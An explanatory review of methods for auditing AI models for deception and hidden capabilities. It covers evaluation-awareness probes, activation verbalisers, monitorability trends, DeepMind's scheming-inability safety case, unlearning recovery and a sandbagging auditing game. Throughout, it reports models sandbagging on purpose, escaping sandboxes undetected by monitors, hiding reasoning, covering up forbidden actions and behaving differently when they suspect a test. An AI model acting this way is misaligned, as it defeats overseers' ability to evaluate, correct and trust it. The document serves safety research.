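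By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports probes that separated evaluation from deployment in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. The two results are compatible because the labels differ. Those probes classified prompts by whether they came from a test, which might be possible from style even if the model made no judgement about being tested. The detectors in the Qwen experiment were meant to predict whether the model itself would signal a test.

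However, the symbol is an imperfect label. It appeared in 99.7% of the model's answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but also in 14.8% of ordinary user conversations. When the prompt stated that the interaction was an evaluation, the symbol appeared in 94.3% of answers to one set of harmful requests but only 0.4% of runs in a test of misaligned agents. A model that has been told it is being evaluated presumably knows it, so in agent tasks a missing symbol is weak evidence of what the model believes. Some of the detectors' apparent mistakes may therefore be due to incorrect labels.

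The experiment did not include natural language autoencoders, and newer tools might do better. Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe an improved Jacobian lens that more reliably shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. But Donnelly and colleagues consider their model an easy case, since it relies on conspicuous clues. To show that a model did not recognise a test, a developer should first show that the detector works on a case like this one.

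### When a verbaliser mentions nothing

The Claude audits found faulty training data, unspoken references to tests and a model that apparently represented a grader internally. These findings are diagnoses or claims that something is present, and the researchers could strengthen many of them with other evidence. Claims that something is absent are harder to support because nobody has measured how often the verbaliser misses something that a real model represents.

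The blackmail test shows that the verbaliser misses some suspicions of being tested. It was the only evaluation in which Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in more than 5% of transcripts, and the rate measured from its activations was lower than the rate in its writing. Sampling explains part of the gap. If a remark takes up 20 tokens of a 5,000-token answer, 50 random tokens will miss it about 82% of the time. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also applied the verbaliser to tokens right next to such remarks, and its descriptions did not mention a test either. The verbaliser could therefore also miss suspicions that the model does not write down.

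The verbaliser writes around 500 tokens for each activation, so using it on every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, and agents often produce more than that. The verbaliser would help most with a flaw that affects much of what a model does. If such a flaw left a trace in one description in 100, reading the descriptions for 50 tokens from each of ten transcripts would find it with a probability of over 99%. That matters for claims like the one in Anthropic's August risk report that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. A flaw with a rare trigger, like path C in the toy example, would leave no trace in the transcripts.

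Reading more descriptions also can't reveal what the verbaliser is unable to put into words. A model with a planted backdoor may be unable to describe its own trigger, even when other methods can detect it. A high explained variance wouldn't rule out such a gap, because it would barely change if the descriptions missed a rare direction like the one for sabotage in the earlier example. The verbaliser is also derived from the model under audit. Anthropic's researchers think it may report honestly even if the original model would not, because its reward depends on describing the activation fully. That is reasonable, but nobody has tested it on a model that was trying to hide something from its verbaliser.

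### Monitoring as models write down less

Internal evidence is becoming more necessary because behavioural evidence is getting weaker. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how methods for auditing and monitoring AI might erode. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues have since tested frontier models before release. They found that many of the properties that make the models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

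One of these properties is that a model has to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. The best earlier model in the tests could only solve problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models leave content out without being told to.

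Monitoring only a model's actions is an unreliable alternative. In another experiment, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (restricted environments) while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

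AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the same model, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. At that rate, evaluation awareness is clearly present, but an auditor also needs to know whether the model would behave differently without it. A detector of awareness can't establish that alone. Researchers would have to suppress the awareness, as Anthropic did by steering Opus 4.6, and show that they had changed only the model's belief that it might be in a test.

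Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities partly for these reasons. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks and now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, which makes monitors that read activations more urgent. The team also spends more time investigating incidents in which models have attacked real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time. They begin with a known event, so the auditor is looking for a cause and doesn't have to prove that nothing happened.

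Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. According to Lindsey, these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. AISI likewise concludes that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning, so developers still depend on it even as models need it less.

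## Arguing that a model lacks a dangerous capability

A developer can argue that a model lacks the skill to cause serious harm by deceiving, instead of showing that it isn't inclined to deceive. Google DeepMind made this argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, using only behavioural tests. But a model can fail a test of an ability it has, either because the test doesn't elicit the ability or because the model deliberately underperforms. A developer has to rule out both explanations to support a claim that the model lacks the ability.

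### Google DeepMind's scheming inability case

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote the safety case for models that the company uses internally. The top claim is that a given model, in a given deployment, could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned. The argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans.
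2. The model lacks at least one of these.

A model has situational awareness if it understands that it is an AI agent in a particular environment and can use that knowledge. The first step relies on published research for situational awareness and on an analogy with employees for stealth. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to succeed at sabotage. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists the threats behind this reasoning as sabotage of code, research and people's decisions.

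The evidence for the second step comes from eleven tests of awareness and five of stealth. In most of the awareness tests, an agent can finish its task only if it notices and changes a restriction in its own settings. The stealth tests include covering up a forbidden action and getting past a monitor. According to the technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro never succeeded on eight of the awareness tests in 50 trials and had low success rates on three of the stealth tests.

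Gemini 3 Pro later passed three of eleven awareness tests and one of four stealth tests. Google described this part of its assessment as exploratory and did not tie it to explicit criteria for accepting risk. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, now includes a capability level for stealth and situational awareness. If a model is below all the framework's levels, Google accepts the risk because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. Google's policy therefore also depends on evidence of inability.

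### The external review

In April 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and others published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing the case. They worked out how the system could cause harm, looked for flaws in each step, judged how strongly the test results supported the claims, and wrote three counter-arguments. They had little contact with Google DeepMind and could not tell whether it had used the case in any deployment decision. They still held the case to the standard for such a decision, which is stricter than the usual standard for exploratory research.

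The top claim covered all severe harm from misalignment, but the argument covered only scheming. Phuong and colleagues did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to define it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. Phuong and colleagues also did not say whether internal deployment included all of Google, with about 185,000 employees.

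To test the first step, the reviewers looked for cases of severe harm that involved no stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital caused losses of over $460 million, though this is below the reviewers' threshold. Both were accidents, so they don't show that a model could carry out a deliberate plan unnoticed. But the CrowdStrike case undermines the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and the requirement for exceptional stealth was based on that premise.

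A deployment can also supply some of what the model lacks. For example, its prompts, memory and tools may give the model information about its surroundings that the model would otherwise have to work out. The tests mostly examined the model without this support.

The reviewers also found less evidence for the second step than the number of tests suggests. Nine of the eleven awareness tests follow the same pattern, so the reviewers counted the eleven as only about three distinct tests. A model could fail the awareness tests because it uses tools badly or gives up too soon, and the tests don't allow awareness to build up over several sessions. Only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support. In another stealth test, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection, which the reviewers counted as weak evidence against the claim.

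For each result, the reviewers asked how much more likely that result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show the target behaviours on these tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the stealth or awareness that would matter in deployment.

### What a failed test leaves open

One of the reviewers' counter-arguments is that the awareness tests record only what a model does, so a model that doesn't notice the restriction gets the same score as one that notices it and chooses not to act. Phuong and colleagues took no measures against sandbagging and did not examine the model's internal states. They acknowledged that sandbagging or poor elicitation (failing to draw out a model's full ability) could have distorted the results. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) has the same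 weakness. It claims that the company's models have weak deception capabilities on complex tasks, but adds, "We lack high confidence in our elicitation of these capabilities."

To show from a model's internals that it cannot do a dangerous task, a safety case would have to rule out every way the model could do it. For example, the model could use knowledge it does not normally express, combine skills that are harmless separately, or apply an ability it withheld during the test. Even an accurate probe for one piece of dangerous knowledge cannot rule out all of these.

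A probe reads activations, but knowledge is stored in the weights and may not appear in the activations that a particular prompt produces. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an example from unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget something. One unlearning method, RMU, disturbs a model's activations when the model processes dangerous material. Because those activations are what a probe reads, probes on the treated models don't find the knowledge, but jailbreaks can still bring it out.

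Removing a known mechanism doesn't prove that the model lacks the capability either. Other components can take over, as the backup heads in GPT-2 did, and further training can restore what an edit suppressed. In a controlled experiment, *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited a memorised secret out of a model by changing its attention weights, its MLP, both, or its embedding (the table that turns tokens into numbers). In every case, training on the secret restored it within one to three steps.

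In the same experiment, two methods disagreed about whether the knowledge was gone. Researchers trained the edited model on related text that did not contain the secret, and after 50 steps it still gave the secret a probability below 0.3%. But a probe detected the memorised secret perfectly throughout. An auditor who relied only on this indirect retraining would have concluded that the secret was gone.

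### Knowledge that returns after unlearning

Deeb and Roger designed a test to distinguish hidden knowledge from removed knowledge. They first made a model unlearn a set of independent facts, such as the years of major 20th-century events. They then retrained it on four-fifths of those facts and tested it on the rest. Learning when one event happened doesn't reveal the date of an unrelated one, so if the model can answer the remaining questions, it probably still had the knowledge. They calculated

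recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

with both accuracies measured on the facts left out of the retraining. For knowledge that Llama 3 8B had learned in its original training, the rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods, when unlearning had left the model's other abilities largely intact. The formula doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scored 80% on four-option questions, a model that knew nothing would score 25% and have a recovery rate of 31%. But 88% is still far above that.

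Two of the methods did better on invented birthdays that had been taught to the model for the study, with recovery rates below 35%, about what guessing would produce. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added late in training are easier to erase. A developer who validates an unlearning method on newly taught facts may therefore overestimate how well it removes older ones.

Recent studies confirm that suppressed knowledge is often recoverable. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that changing a model's weights directly, such as by retraining the model or removing some of the weights, often restored accuracy to near its original level. *BLADE* (2026) introduces a method that ranked first of eight in one comparison, in which a language model judged how well each method combined forgetting with keeping other knowledge. But its performance dropped after researchers retrained the model on the forgotten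 data for a single pass. *K-Bench* (2026) points out that many unlearning methods rely on the assumption that a model's answers to test questions are enough to reveal what it still knows.

*The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) proposes detecting suppressed knowledge from the way activations fragment. Its experiments include four attempts to recover or detect the knowledge after unlearning, such as giving the model worked examples or steering its activations. An internal detector needs to be checked against attempts like these to show that it responds when recoverable knowledge is present.

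### Models that never saw the data

Developers can instead keep the dangerous material out of training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after filtering out documents related to dangerous biology. Their strongest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, which was about 8% to 9% of the data. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They measured the models' knowledge with questions about biology that is related to biological weapons but not itself dangerous.

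The filtered models still did poorly after 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology. O'Brien and colleagues compared them with models trained on all the data and then treated with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful material. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, even when the retraining text was harmless Wikipedia articles. These articles could not have taught the circuit-broken models the biology, so those models must still have had the knowledge.

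Filtering the training data gives an auditor a reason to expect that the knowledge is absent, whereas editing a finished model does not. It also meets Feakins and colleagues' demand for safety arguments based on how developers build a system. But the filtered models could still answer questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, except when the researchers also retrained the models. A developer can therefore claim that a filtered model doesn't know something, but not that it couldn't help someone who supplies the information or gives it a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues argue that giving the model a search tool may add little danger, because the person could have used the same tool directly.

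### An auditing game on deliberate underperformance

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes the UK AI Security Institute's game, mentioned earlier, in which investigators looked for models that underperform on purpose. A red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, performed like a weaker model unless the prompt contained a hidden cue. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak only on hacking challenges. The other three performed normally, but two of them had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might mislead investigators.

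The blue team had 160 person-hours to examine the five models without retraining them. It classified only one correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and recommended deploying only Cedar, which was one of the other two. One of the models it suspected was a copy of its trusted comparison model with added layers that did nothing. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain, the team classified two models correctly.

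The table includes methods that the researchers tried only after the game, when they knew the answers.

| Method | Cedar | Oak | Signals when models were not underperforming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception probes | Higher scores on many tasks | No useful signal | Double negatives set the probes off |
| Feature dictionary | Features for errors, hedging and refusal | Similar features | The original Llama model had a prominent refusal feature on tests it did not refuse |
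| Adding noise to the weights | Small, inconsistent gains | Small, inconsistent gains | Often similar gains |
| Retraining on one correct example | Full performance | Full performance | Gains of about 10 points on some tasks, and more on noughts and crosses |

The deception probes flagged Cedar during the game, but the blue team did not trust them enough to act on the result. The team had tested the probes by telling models to underperform and checking whether the scores rose. This test exposed the faulty probe on Oak, but it could not show that Cedar's high scores meant deliberate underperformance. In noughts and crosses, Cedar's scores tended to be higher when it played correctly than when it blundered.

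Oak shows why elicitation has to target the capability that the claim is about. The blue team did not have time to retrain Oak on a hacking example, so they tried examples from other tasks. These did not improve Oak's hacking, and the team cleared the model. After the game, a single correct hacking example raised Oak's accuracy by about 35 percentage points.

Retraining recovered the full ability of both sandbagging models, but two successes are too few to show a low miss rate. Taylor and colleagues also warn that hidden abilities may be easier to elicit from models trained to respond to a cue than from models that underperform without being deliberately trained to.

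### Revealing a skill or teaching it

A higher score after retraining might mean that the model learned the skill during retraining. Retraining on the forgotten material, as in the *BLADE* experiment, cannot rule this out. Deeb and Roger could rule it out because they tested the model on facts separate from those used in retraining. *Beyond Forgetting* provides similar evidence. Retraining on either biology or cybersecurity also recovered knowledge of the other, while retraining on unrelated text did not.

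Researchers can also apply the same retraining to a model known to lack the knowledge. Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen the invented birthdays, and it scored at most 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The filtered biology models could serve the same purpose. If a suspect model gains 30 points and a comparable model without the knowledge gains five, the suspect model probably already had most of the knowledge behind the difference.

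Skills are harder to test because they don't divide into independent facts. For instance, Deeb and Roger could not see how to split coding so that practising one part would not help with another. Oak's accuracy rose by only 13 points when researchers gave it the hidden cue, so the cue does not account for roughly 22 points of its gain from retraining. The model may have learned something from the example, or the example may have brought out ability that the cue did not.

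A model can also answer multiple-choice questions correctly by using cues in the options instead of knowledge of the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the biology benchmark they started from, while their unfiltered model, which was trained on the dangerous material, scored only about 50%. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also used a version that never showed the model the options together.

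Retraining a model to test for a dangerous skill may teach the skill rather than reveal it. If the model still fails after retraining, this possibility makes the failure stronger evidence that the skill is absent. If the model succeeds and its weights are public, it hardly matters whether it already had the skill, because anyone could repeat the retraining. The distinction matters most when users cannot retrain the model. Its developer could then wrongly conclude that a safe model is dangerous, and would need a comparison model to find out whether retraining taught the skill.

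### Ruling out capability and ruling out deception

A claim about capability concerns the best performance that anyone covered by the safety case could get from the model. An auditor can therefore change the prompt, add tools or retrain the model, and any success counts against the claim. Because the score reflects whatever mechanism the model uses, the auditor doesn't need a complete or unique account of it. Internal evidence mainly has to show that the elicitation was adequate.

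An auditor cannot test for deception by training a model to deceive, because success would show only that the model can. The safety case depends on what the model does for its own reasons in deployment. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports misbehaviour in about 2% to 3% of simulated scenarios, and up to 8% when an automated auditor tried to provoke it. Gemini sometimes recognised the scenarios as tests, which typically made it behave more safely, so neither figure is an upper limit for deployment. To rule out deception, internal evidence would have to identify the model's beliefs and aims correctly and cover every way it might deceive.

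If a model may underperform on purpose, an auditor has to rule out that form of deception before trusting a capability test. This is a narrower claim than that the model never deceives, because it covers only a limited set of test runs, which the auditor can record in full and repeat. The auditor can also try the same elicitation on model organisms with a hidden ability, to measure how often it fails to reveal that ability.

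Internal evidence would be most useful where retraining is least reliable. For open-ended work such as research, developers may have no correct examples to train on. A capable model might also perform well whenever it recognises training and continue to underperform elsewhere. If developers use reinforcement learning instead, the model might underperform so consistently that there is no good performance to reward. An auditor would then want a detector of deliberate underperformance that works during training. The auditor would first have to show that the detector catches a narrow case like Oak, which the probes missed.
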